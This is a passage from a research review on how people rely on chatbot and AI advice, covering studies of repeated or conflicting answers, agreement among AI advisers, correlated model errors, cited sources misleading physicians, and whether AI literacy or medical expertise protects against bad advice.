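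People who read two conflicting passages are missing from this table because their passages had no majority answer. Their accuracy depends on which passage they believe. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent. Out of 100 pairs of answers, both answers are right in 81 pairs, both are wrong in one, and the answers conflict in 18. A reader who picks at random when the answers conflict is right 81 + 9 = 90 times, as often as someone who believes a single answer. A second answer makes people more accurate only if they resolve more than half of the conflicts correctly or look elsewhere when the answers conflict.

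Participants who saw three passages and noticed a conflict said they chose the one that seemed "more logical", was more "fluent" or matched what they already thought. Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy. Prior knowledge is a better guide, but people often ask a chatbot because they have little of it.

### Ten answers at once

Swoopes and colleagues tested a much larger display with 19 people at their university, nearly all of them students and many in computer science. Each person worked on one question: the puzzle about Keira and Clarissa from the first section, who invented the lightbulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, or how to keep a healthy work-life balance. They saw that question with one answer from GPT-4, with ten answers, and with ten answers in which similar sentences were highlighted in matching colours. The order varied between participants.

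After each display, participants rated their workload, their trust in the system and how human it seemed, and none of these ratings differed significantly between the three displays. With so few people, the study could have missed quite large effects, and participants had little inclination to see machines as human to begin with. Swoopes and colleagues did not report whether people answered the questions more accurately when shown ten answers, so the study provides no direct evidence about overreliance.

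The interviews show why an average trust score might not change. Variation made some people doubt the model. One participant, who had worked on the puzzle, was inclined to trust a single answer but concluded from the ten answers that "it has no idea what it's talking about". Another saw the differences between answers about the lightbulb as a sign of wide knowledge and called the model "really knowledgeable", whether or not all the facts were true. A third thought that variation made the model more human, because a person asked the same thing ten times would also give varying replies.

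These reactions partly fit the questions, because ten different tips on work-life balance can all be useful but ten different solutions to a logic puzzle can't all be right. But a user who doesn't know which kind of question they have asked could mistake contradictory medical advice for a range of useful options.

Agreement among the answers could also mislead people. One participant said that if the main answer never changed, "I wouldn't even check Google." In the puzzle, anyone who relied on the most common opening would have chosen the wrong person.

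### Noticing inconsistency and losing trust

People may also lose trust over differences unrelated to accuracy. Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy (2026), in *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, gave 31 engineering students verbal reasoning questions and a chatbot to help them. The researchers sent the chatbot's replies themselves, using prepared text in four styles: short bullet points with emoji, long explanations, poorly organised lists and vague hints. They changed the style from question to question but did not vary whether the information was correct.

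Students who noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust (a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match). How much they noticed was almost unrelated to how many questions they got right (0.07). Srinivasaprasad and colleagues conclude that inconsistency threatens trust more than performance, and that people might abandon a tool that works.

The first correlation partly reflects the wording of the survey, which asked whether "inconsistencies in the AI's responses" had affected students' trust. Students who had noticed none had little reason to report an effect. The second is imprecise, because with 31 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. The researchers also compared students with one another, and all the students saw all four styles, so the study doesn't show how a more consistent chatbot would have affected them.

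Style still matters for teaching people about variation, because someone who has learned that inconsistency is a warning sign could react to a change from bullet points to paragraphs, which doesn't affect whether the advice is right. In this study, 86% of the students who answered a question about comprehension said poorly organised replies made it harder, and 48% said inconsistent replies did.

### Contradictions inside one answer

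A reader can also find an inconsistency without asking twice, because a single answer sometimes contradicts itself. Kim, who led the experiment on random hedges, studied this with Vaughan and other colleagues in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They had 308 US adults answer eight hard factual questions with help from Theta, the fictitious chatbot that Chen and colleagues later used to test their videos. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

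| Share who gave Theta's answer | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right (H) | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When it was wrong (F) | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discernment (H − F) | −11.0 points | −4.6 points | 5.2 points | 3.0 points |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones when there was no explanation. Without sources, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, probably because most people's own hunches about these questions were wrong.

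Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People gave Theta's wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't (p = .002). Without an explanation, they gave it about 73% of the time. The contradictions therefore seem to have removed the explanations' persuasive effect, but most people still gave the wrong answer.

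None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so Kim and colleagues could not test whether contradictions also make people less likely to accept right answers. Chen and colleagues later put contradictions in right answers too, and people agreed with contradictory answers less often overall. But that comparison pools right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether contradictions reduce agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. Contradictions may also have been unusually common among the wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' study, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue for each wrong answer. A model may defend a mistake more coherently when it made that mistake unprompted.

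These contradictions appeared in a single paragraph on one screen. Contradictions between separate answers are harder to notice, since users have to ask again and remember the first answer. A smaller study by the same team comes closer to that situation. Sixteen people worked on three questions each using ChatGPT, then returned to the same questions with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as challenging the first reply. They reported more confidence in 19 of the 47 completed repeats and less in eight, but corrected a wrong answer in only three. ChatGPT had given the right answer the second time in two of those three.

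Some participants made good use of conflicting replies. One noticed that ChatGPT had changed the year of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. Others grew more confident when ChatGPT repeated an answer, which is reasonable only if it rarely repeats its errors.

### Checking each claim against other samples

Software can also compare the answers for users. *RELIC* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that checks a long answer claim by claim. The program splits the model's main answer into short claims, such as "Rodrigo is Spanish". It turns each claim into a question ("What is Rodrigo's nationality?") and looks for the answer in each of the model's other responses. It then groups replies that mean the same thing and counts how many support the claim, contradict it or don't mention it. Small coloured bars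 above the text show these counts, and users can click them to see the sentences behind the counts.

In one example, a user checked a biography of Don Featherstone, who designed the pink plastic flamingo. The main answer gave his birth year as 1936. More than half of the samples agreed, while others gave years from 1920 to 1933, and the user kept 1936. The samples disagreed about the town where Featherstone was born but mostly placed it in Massachusetts, so the user dropped the town and kept the state. An experiment that only lets users accept or reject an answer would miss this sensible response to disagreement.

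Ten people tried the interface on this biography. They found it easy to use (5.7 out of 7 on average) but were less confident using it (4.6). Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group and did not count the errors people caught or the true statements they deleted. Participants disagreed about what to do with a claim that most samples left out. One would remove it, and another would keep a minor detail unless something contradicted it.

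Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that counting supporting samples can't reveal an error that most samples share. Several participants wanted outside evidence for that reason, and one suggested comparing different language models.

### Reading time and the number of answers

Few people will compare answers without such help. All ten users of RELIC said that with ordinary chatbots they would never deliberately ask a question several times and compare the replies, which one called "mentally intensive". In an earlier study for the same project, five people answered questions using as many generated answers as they liked, and none generated more than five per question. One said they would "still only select three at random for inspection" even if given ten.

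Professionals have the same difficulty. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. The interviewees often generated five to ten answers to get a feel for a model but found the resulting block of text overwhelming. Reif and colleagues built GROVE, a display that merges the answers into a map of branching paths, with shared wording shown once. In three online experiments with 47, 44 and 40 people, the map made it easier to judge which of two sets of answers was more varied, but a plain list worked better for finding specific differences. The list would therefore probably work better for someone looking for a wrong dose.

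How much each extra answer adds depends on how the model's answers are split. The table assumes two possible answers, 180-word replies and a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

| Answers read | Chance of seeing a disagreement, 70–30 split | Chance of seeing a disagreement, 90–10 split | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 18% | 1.5 minutes |
| 3 | 63% | 27% | 2.3 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 3.8 minutes |
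| 10 | 97% | 65% | 7.5 minutes |

If answers split 70–30, seeing a second answer raises the chance of noticing a disagreement by 42 percentage points, and a third raises it by another 21. Going from five answers to ten adds only 14 points and takes almost four more minutes of reading. The extra answers help only people who read them. Swoopes and colleagues allowed participants two minutes for one answer and four minutes for ten unhighlighted ones, or 24 seconds each. They suspect the extra text didn't raise reported workload because people may not have engaged with it thoroughly.

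Lee and colleagues recommend showing two answers when a model is right less than about 90% of the time, and one when it is more accurate. When they resampled their data to imitate models of different accuracy, two passages improved comprehension at every accuracy level compared with one. Three reduced it, although this harm disappeared as accuracy approached 100%. They suggest that readers of three passages may have skimmed, and that many chose the majority answer.

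The evidence for showing exactly two passages is weak. In the simulation, two passages helped most when the model was most accurate, which is when conflicts are rarest, so conflict is unlikely to explain the benefit. If errors were independent, a model that is right 98% of the time would produce two right passages about 96% of the time. The result at that accuracy therefore depends mostly on the 18 people who read two right passages and the 18 who read one. The advice to show a single answer when accuracy is above 90% also doesn't follow from this pattern. It makes more sense as a judgement about effort, since a second answer from an accurate model rarely adds information.

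Instead of reading a second answer, users could spend the time checking a source, which can correct an error that the model would repeat in every sample if the source is good. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a link spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who saw links but opened none. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Also, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link.

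Lee and colleagues also propose a compromise in which a program draws many samples, groups them by their main answer and shows the reader only the two most common answers, with the share of samples behind each. The reader would compare two texts but benefit from a much larger sample. Without the shares, a mistake that appears in one of ten samples would look as well supported as the answer in the other nine.

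## Does agreement between answers make people trust a wrong one more?

When several answers share an error, a display meant to expose mistakes shows agreement instead. Interviews by Swoopes and colleagues suggested that this can reassure users. In the experiments below, agreement made people accept more advice, both right and wrong. None of the experiments used repeated samples from one chatbot, so they are better evidence of how people react to agreement than of how much a repeated answer should be trusted.

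### Panels of AI advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AI advisers. In the first of two studies, 260 online workers each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. For each case, they answered alone, read each adviser's prediction and reasons in turn, and answered again.

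The advisers were decision trees (simple prediction programs), not chatbots, although GPT-4o wrote the explanations for their predictions. Each tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), while people's first answers were right 64% of the time.

Final answers were more accurate with three advisers than with one in the income task (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and the dating task (68% compared with 64%), but not clearly so in the reoffending task. Accuracy with five advisers was not significantly better than with one in any task.

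The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the panel's majority. The figures are simple averages of the three tasks.

| Panel's vote | Moved to the majority's answer | Moved when the majority was right (relative AI reliance) | Kept own right answer when it was wrong (relative self-reliance) | Gap between moving to right and wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 68% | 68% | 32% | −1 point |
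| 2–1 | 36% | 38% | 67% | 5 points |
| 5–0 | 73% | 77% | 41% | 17 points |
| 4–1 | 51% | 53% | 54% | 7 points |
| 3–2 | 26% | 26% | 73% | −1 point |

People switched to the answer of a unanimous panel of three advisers almost twice as often as to that of a 2–1 majority, and about as readily when the panel was wrong as when it was right. When all three advisers were wrong, people gave up a right answer 68% of the time, compared with 33% when one adviser dissented. The effect was strongest for income, where people gave up 79% of their right answers when a unanimous panel was wrong.

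Following a unanimous panel was still sensible on average, because the advisers agreed mostly on cases they judged correctly. Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the advisers agreed, so the unanimous and split panels concerned different cases, and some of the difference in behaviour may come from the cases themselves. Unanimous panels were also seldom wrong, so the figures for relative self-reliance rest on few decisions per person, and the 17-point gap for panels of five may be partly noise.

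People seem to have treated agreement mainly as evidence that an answer was correct. One participant wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Average ratings of how pushy the advisers felt were below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. In the second study, another 88 people saw panels of three with human faces, names and a chatty tone. These human features had no detectable effect on accuracy or on how often people switched. A few participants described social pressure, but most of the effect probably doesn't depend on it.

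### What a dissenting adviser changes

One dissenter in a panel of five lowered the share of people who switched to the majority's answer from 73% to 51%. The drop was statistically significant in the reoffending and dating tasks but not in the income task. The dissenter did not reliably help people resist errors. Relative self-reliance rose for income and dating and fell for reoffending, but none of these changes was significant. People also switched to the majority's answer less often when it was right.

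For reoffending, this led to worse decisions when people had initially disagreed with the majority. Their final answers were right 67% of the time after unanimous advice and 37% after a 4–1 split. The figures were 62% and 49% for dating, and 56% and 75% for income, but neither difference was significant.

Comparing people's answers before and after the advice gives a more favourable result. Accuracy rose after 4–1 advice in all three tasks, and after 2–1 advice too. Unanimous advice from three advisers raised it for reoffending and dating, but not for income, where people were already accurate on those cases. Accuracy did not detectably rise after 3–2 advice. Advice with one dissenter was therefore better than no advice, but the dissenter did not make people better at choosing when to follow it.

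Confidence also varied with agreement. On the income task, it rose from 3.90 to 4.41 out of 6 when all three advisers agreed and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 when they disagreed.

### Agreement that carried no information

The used-car experiment avoids the main weakness of the panel study because agreement between its verdicts did not indicate which advice was right. For each car, Mishra and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for three verdicts on the price, one based on the photographs, one on the technical data, and one on both. They chose 64 cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, both when the other two verdicts agreed and when they disagreed. The right answers came from three car experts, who had decided which prices were too high.

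All 240 participants saw the combined verdict, but only half saw the partial ones. The table pools the groups with and without written explanations.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial verdicts agreed, hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% | 8.3 points |
| Partial verdicts agreed, shown | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 points |
| Partial verdicts disagreed, hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% | 15.0 points |
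| Partial verdicts disagreed, shown | 69.4% | 53.3% | 16.1 points |

Seeing partial verdicts that agreed raised acceptance of right advice by about 9 percentage points and of wrong advice by 12.5. People became more inclined to accept advice (c fell from −0.43 to −0.76) but no better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ was 0.23 without the partial verdicts and 0.17 with them). Seeing partial verdicts that disagreed had almost no effect. The difference between cars with agreeing partial verdicts and cars with disagreeing ones is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001), but each group had only eight wrong verdicts, so the exact percentages could depend on a few unusual cars.

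The fullest display, with partial verdicts and an explanation for each, raised acceptance of both right and wrong advice across all the cars, as the first section shows. Discernment rose only slightly, from 11.6 points to 12.8. Most of the harm seems to have come from the partial verdicts. Adding them alone lowered rejection of wrong advice from 43.8% to about 36%, while adding an explanation alone lowered it to 40%.

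On the cars where the partial verdicts agreed, showing them still raised accuracy by 3.8 points, because most of the advice was right. If more than about 42% of the advice had been wrong and people had accepted it at the same rates, showing the partial verdicts would have lowered accuracy.

Mishra and colleagues caution that disagreement carried no information in their design either. They can't say whether people would have used it as a warning if it had predicted errors, as disagreement between samples often does. Participants also got no feedback, so they couldn't learn that agreement was uninformative. Trusting agreement is often reasonable, and the experiment shows only that people did so where it didn't help.

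Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the partial verdicts only when they conflict. That would remove the visible agreement, but users might learn to assume the advice is safe whenever they see no conflict, as some of Mei and colleagues' participants did with unmarked text.

### Agreement with a person

Agreement can also involve a human. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players competed in teams, each with two AI systems. Each team gave an answer, saw both systems' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer.

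When both systems gave the same right answer, teams that had been wrong switched to it 82% of the time. They switched only 45% of the time when the systems disagreed, even if one was right. Teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of cases overall, but in more than 10% of cases when both systems made the same mistake.

Agreement with the team's own mistake did more harm. When one system repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. The same could happen to a chatbot user who holds a common misconception if the chatbot repeats it. These comparisons are observational, and questions on which two systems make the same mistake may simply be harder. Experienced trivia players also know far more about their subject than most people know about medicine.

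In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 135 US adults discuss everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered to get a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

Agreement made the recommendation seem more credible but, according to the journal abstract, also made the doctor seem lazier. Disagreement made the medical judgement seem more uncertain, which lowered trust in the doctor. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* reports that the effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like. However, it links the impression of laziness with disagreement, so that part of the result is unclear.

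Dr. Alex gave everyone the same kind of recommendation, and none were wrong. The study therefore shows that a second opinion can raise or lower trust in advice, but not whether agreement makes people accept bad advice. The effect may not extend to less direct forms of agreement. In *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?*, 415 people read a doctor's online profile that mentioned 90% agreement with either AI systems or human experts. Neither version significantly changed how credible the doctor seemed overall. Among people without a strong belief in the strengths of machines, agreement with AI made the doctor seem less competent.

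### How much agreement is worth

The trust that agreement deserves depends on whether the answers could have gone wrong separately. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work this out for yes-or-no questions. If K independent advisers are each right with probability p and all agree, the chance that they are right is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^K)

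Repeated samples of one model don't follow this formula across a mixture of questions, because some are much harder for the model than others. Suppose it answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It always gets the same 85 right and the same five wrong, and on the other ten it gives either answer half the time. Its accuracy is 90% on average, but asking again can reveal errors only on those ten questions.

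| Answers, all agreeing | Chance they are right, independent advisers | Chance they are right, samples of this model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 92.1% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 93.2% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 94.4% |

The chance that matching samples are right never exceeds about 94.4%, no matter how many there are, because samples always agree on the five fixed errors. Someone who treated three matching samples as independent opinions would expect an error about once in 700 cases, but the real rate is about one in 15. Sasahara and colleagues also point out that if a model is usually wrong on a question, drawing more samples makes a wrong majority more likely, and the size of the split doesn't indicate that the majority is wrong.

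Asking chatbots from different companies helps more, but their answers are not independent either. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten sets of test questions, drawing five answers per question. Pairs of models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, even after allowing for wrong options that most models tend to choose. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, this excess was 0.17 for pairs whose writing shared the most patterns and 0.09 for pairs whose writing shared the fewest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. As chatbots improve, they may therefore agree more often on the mistakes they still make.

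*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a more pessimistic estimate. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It concludes that consulting all three is only marginally more informative than consulting one. This probably overstates the problem for factual questions, because forecasters can make identical errors just by being equally unsure, as two who always said 50% would. Tan and colleagues' finding that a second model repeated fewer than 10% of another model's consistent errors is more relevant to chatbot users, although it covers only one pair of models.

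Treating overlapping evidence as separate confirmation is called correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models it mathematically. It can affect even people who ask a chatbot only once. Someone might read a health claim on a popular website, hear it from a chatbot that learned it from the same website, and count it twice. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, show that a more capable AI system can make people who double-count evidence less accurate. In their model, trusting the system too little can partly cancel the double-counting, so a lesson that only lowers trust might sometimes improve decisions by accident.

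### Can panels stand in for repeated samples?

Each decision tree in the panel study learned from a different random selection of cases and features, all drawn from the same 500 past cases. The used-car verdicts came from one model given different evidence. Repeated samples usually share both the model and the evidence, so their agreement deserves less weight than agreement between separately developed systems. Matching verdicts from photographs and technical data could be better evidence than matching samples, but only if the two kinds of data expose different mistakes.

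People's reactions may carry over more easily, because in each case they see several answers and notice whether they match. But a user who repeats a question knows that the answers come from the same chatbot, and might discount their agreement for that reason. Lee and colleagues' Nobel experiment attributed every passage to one assistant, but it doesn't show whether users do this, because nearly everyone adopted an uncontradicted answer even after a single passage, which left little room for agreement to increase that share.

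A direct test would show everyone the same three matching answers. It would tell half of them that the answers came from three companies' chatbots, and the other half that one chatbot wrote all three. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people treat agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after learning that only independent support should count. If people do the same with chatbots, telling them that one chatbot wrote all the answers may not stop them from treating the same mistake as three separate pieces of evidence.

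## Are people who know more about AI or medicine misled less?

Most of the lessons so far took minutes, and the longest was a two-hour school workshop. Longer training or years of medical practice might protect people better. But doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed some of ChatGPT's mistakes, and nobody knows how they would have done without the course. Medical expertise probably does help, although even specialists gave up right answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

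### After 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and optional recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

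| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Right leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .0001). The averages understate the effect of each error, because they include three cases in which both groups got good advice. Assuming the cases were equally difficult and each error affected only its own case, physicians got the leading diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, instead of 90.5%. That is a large drop, but it also means they resisted or never saw most of the errors.

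The trial can't show how much, if at all, the course helped physicians get the flawed cases right, because it included no untrained physicians. It shows only that physicians with such training can still be misled. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians in Pakistan, can't measure the benefit of training either, because everyone in it had also had AI training. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to assign the course at random and give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice.

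### Wrong answers with sources attached

Lessons about chatbots often recommend checking sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked at what happens when doctors do this. They recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from CORA, which searches medical texts and answers using the language model Llama-4 Scout. The physicians read the passages CORA cited, marked whether each supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answers.

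When physicians reconsidered their answers with CORA, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 pairs of answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking again, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

The next table covers cases in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

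| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer (relative AI reliance) | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong (relative self-reliance) | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |
| Gap between moving to right and wrong advice | 12 points | 26 points |

Physicians were inclined to accept CORA's answer when a citation seemed to support it (c = −0.56) and strongly inclined to reject it when none did (c = 0.91). CORA was right more often when its answer had apparent support, so this was a reasonable cue, but physicians gave it too much weight. They abandoned 15 right answers for wrong ones that seemed to have support, and failed to adopt 33 right answers that didn't. Chanda and colleagues emphasise the safety risk of the first mistake, but the second was more common. Even without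 apparent support, CORA was right in two thirds of its disagreements with physicians.

The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random. A physician who suspected that CORA was right may have read an ambiguous passage as support. The 35% also comes from only 23 decisions. The study therefore does not show that adding a citation to a wrong answer cuts doctors' resistance from 92% to 35%. Chanda and colleagues suggest a better experiment, which would pair right and wrong answers with evidence that supports them, contradicts them or only matches the topic.

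Sources had a better effect on the lay people in Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta than on the physicians. The lay people accepted fewer wrong answers when they got links without an explanation. This may be because they could open whole web pages and look further, whereas the physicians saw only passages that CORA had selected.

### Experts and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested people with and without medical training. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. In another, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming a skin condition from a photograph. The AI system was right about four times out of five in both experiments. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw an explanation,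 sometimes written by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images.

| Change in lay people's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations made lay people follow the system more, whether it was right or wrong. They still improved overall accuracy by 7.7 points because the system was usually right. At these rates, the AI advice with GPT-4V's explanation would do more harm than good if more than about 39% of the predictions were wrong. Lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

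Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of resilience. But without AI, the physicians put the right condition first only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. They could have followed a lot of wrong advice without doing noticeably worse.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which removes the difference in difficulty. They called a participant deferential if the participant was right only on images that the AI system got right. More students than physicians fell into this group (p = .037). However, someone who ignored the system but couldn't diagnose the two or three images it got wrong would also count as deferential. The comparison therefore partly measures who knew less about skin disease.

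An experiment on mammograms gives clearer evidence that experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestions were right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. Very experienced radiologists were misled much less, but still rated fewer than half of those images correctly. The researchers made the first ten suggestions right to build trust, which may have made everyone easier to mislead afterwards.

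In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that expertise might help because experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. This difference could also explain why general warnings seemed to work best when people had something to check an answer against. If so, a course on how chatbots work would not replace medical knowledge, because it wouldn't teach people to tell whether a particular mole looks dangerous.

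Experts may also lose some of this advantage if they see the AI's answer before forming their own. Among physicians who saw GPT-4V's explanations, the share that Xu and colleagues classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Patients who ask a chatbot about a symptom usually see its answer first as well.

### AI literacy and bad advice

Knowing about AI could still help people decide when to look more closely. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?* (Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people with more AI literacy handle bad programming advice better. Under the plan registered before data collection, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, participants would write Python code for three tasks. After each task, they would see code from the AI assistant GitHub Copilot, have the chance to revise their own, and learn how well both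 versions had performed.

Copilot's code would work in the first and third tasks. In the second, half the participants would get code that referred to columns missing from the data file, because Copilot had generated the column names without access to the file. The researchers would measure how much participants changed their code to match Copilot's, from no change to full adoption.

They found that more literate people took less advice, "especially while receiving bad advice, but not exclusively". This looks like a mixture of the invented lessons A and B, with more caution in general and some extra resistance to errors. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the published article, reports that the study sampled 542 US programmers and that advice-taking fell by 3.5% for each standard deviation increase in literacy. If that is right, the overall difference was small.

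The registered predictions were more optimistic. In the abstract that BISE's *Registered Reports* lists as accepted in January 2025, the researchers expected AI-literate people to follow less of the bad advice but take relatively more advice in later tasks. They reasoned that these people would blame the missing file and not give up on Copilot after one mistake. The abstract with the results doesn't report that pattern and refers to "beneficial and detrimental mistrust".

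People with less AI literacy also seem more open to using AI. Longoni, Appel and Tully (2025), in *Knowing Less About AI Makes People More Open to Having It*, found this link across different groups and settings. The link doesn't show that learning about AI would make someone less open to it, although the title suggests cause and effect.

### Would teaching have the same effect?

Leffrang and colleagues assigned the bad advice at random, so they can say how it affected people's behaviour. But they measured AI literacy rather than assigning it, and AI-literate people probably differ from others in many ways. A good programmer might notice that a column doesn't exist without knowing anything about language models. If good programmers also tend to know more about AI, literacy will appear to protect people even if only programming skill does. In that case, teaching a weak programmer about next-word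 prediction wouldn't protect them from bad advice.

The researchers anticipated this problem and planned to adjust for coding skill, using three survey questions and the quality of people's first attempts. These measure skill only roughly, so some of the effect of skill could still look like an effect of AI literacy. The researchers also planned to adjust for trust in AI. If learning about AI makes people more careful by lowering their trust, that adjustment would hide part of the effect of learning.

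Caution could also lead people to learn about AI, rather than the reverse. Someone who has caught a chatbot in several mistakes may grow cautious, then read about how it works to understand why it makes them. Giving another person the same reading wouldn't necessarily make that person cautious.

The effect of teaching people about AI can't be predicted just from how people who already know more about it behave. In an experiment by Pinski and colleagues, described in Leffrang and colleagues' plan, people who read about AI handed over tasks to an AI system more often, by 14.1 percentage points. In the programming experiment, people who already knew more about AI took less of its advice. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Pinski and colleagues' system generally improved people's performance, so relying on it more was often sensible.

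### Thinking you know and knowing

Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes two studies in which people with higher AI literacy were worse at judging their own performance. In the first, 246 people used AI to solve 20 reasoning problems from the US law school entrance exam. They scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. Overestimating by four points means believing that at least four wrong answers are right. The second study, with 452 people, found the same pattern.

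Most participants gave ChatGPT only one prompt per problem, and many pasted in the question. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that sending several prompts might help people judge their answers better. The studies didn't test this, and seeing ChatGPT repeat a mistake could instead make someone more confident in it.

The abstract refers to technical knowledge, but the press release describes the literate participants as those who "considered themselves more AI literate", so participants may have rated their own literacy. If they did, people who generally think highly of their abilities would tend to rate both their AI knowledge and their reasoning highly. The two ratings would then be correlated even if knowing about AI had no effect on anyone's judgement, so the correlation would not show that learning about AI makes people overconfident.

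A test avoids this problem because people can't score well just by being confident. In the disclaimer group of Zhou and colleagues' study, low scorers on the short test felt surer about when to rely on chatbots, roughly the opposite of what the reasoning studies found. The studies asked about different kinds of confidence, so how they measured knowledge may not explain the whole difference. The programming experiment used a scale from *Toward an Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, so it is presumably less vulnerable to people overrating themselves.

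Self-rated knowledge doesn't consistently predict reliance either. The plan for the programming experiment cites a study in which clinicians who called themselves unfamiliar with AI were seven times as likely to follow its treatment recommendations. *AI Literacy*, a student thesis by Christodoulides (2025), found that self-reported literacy did not significantly predict whether people accepted generative AI.

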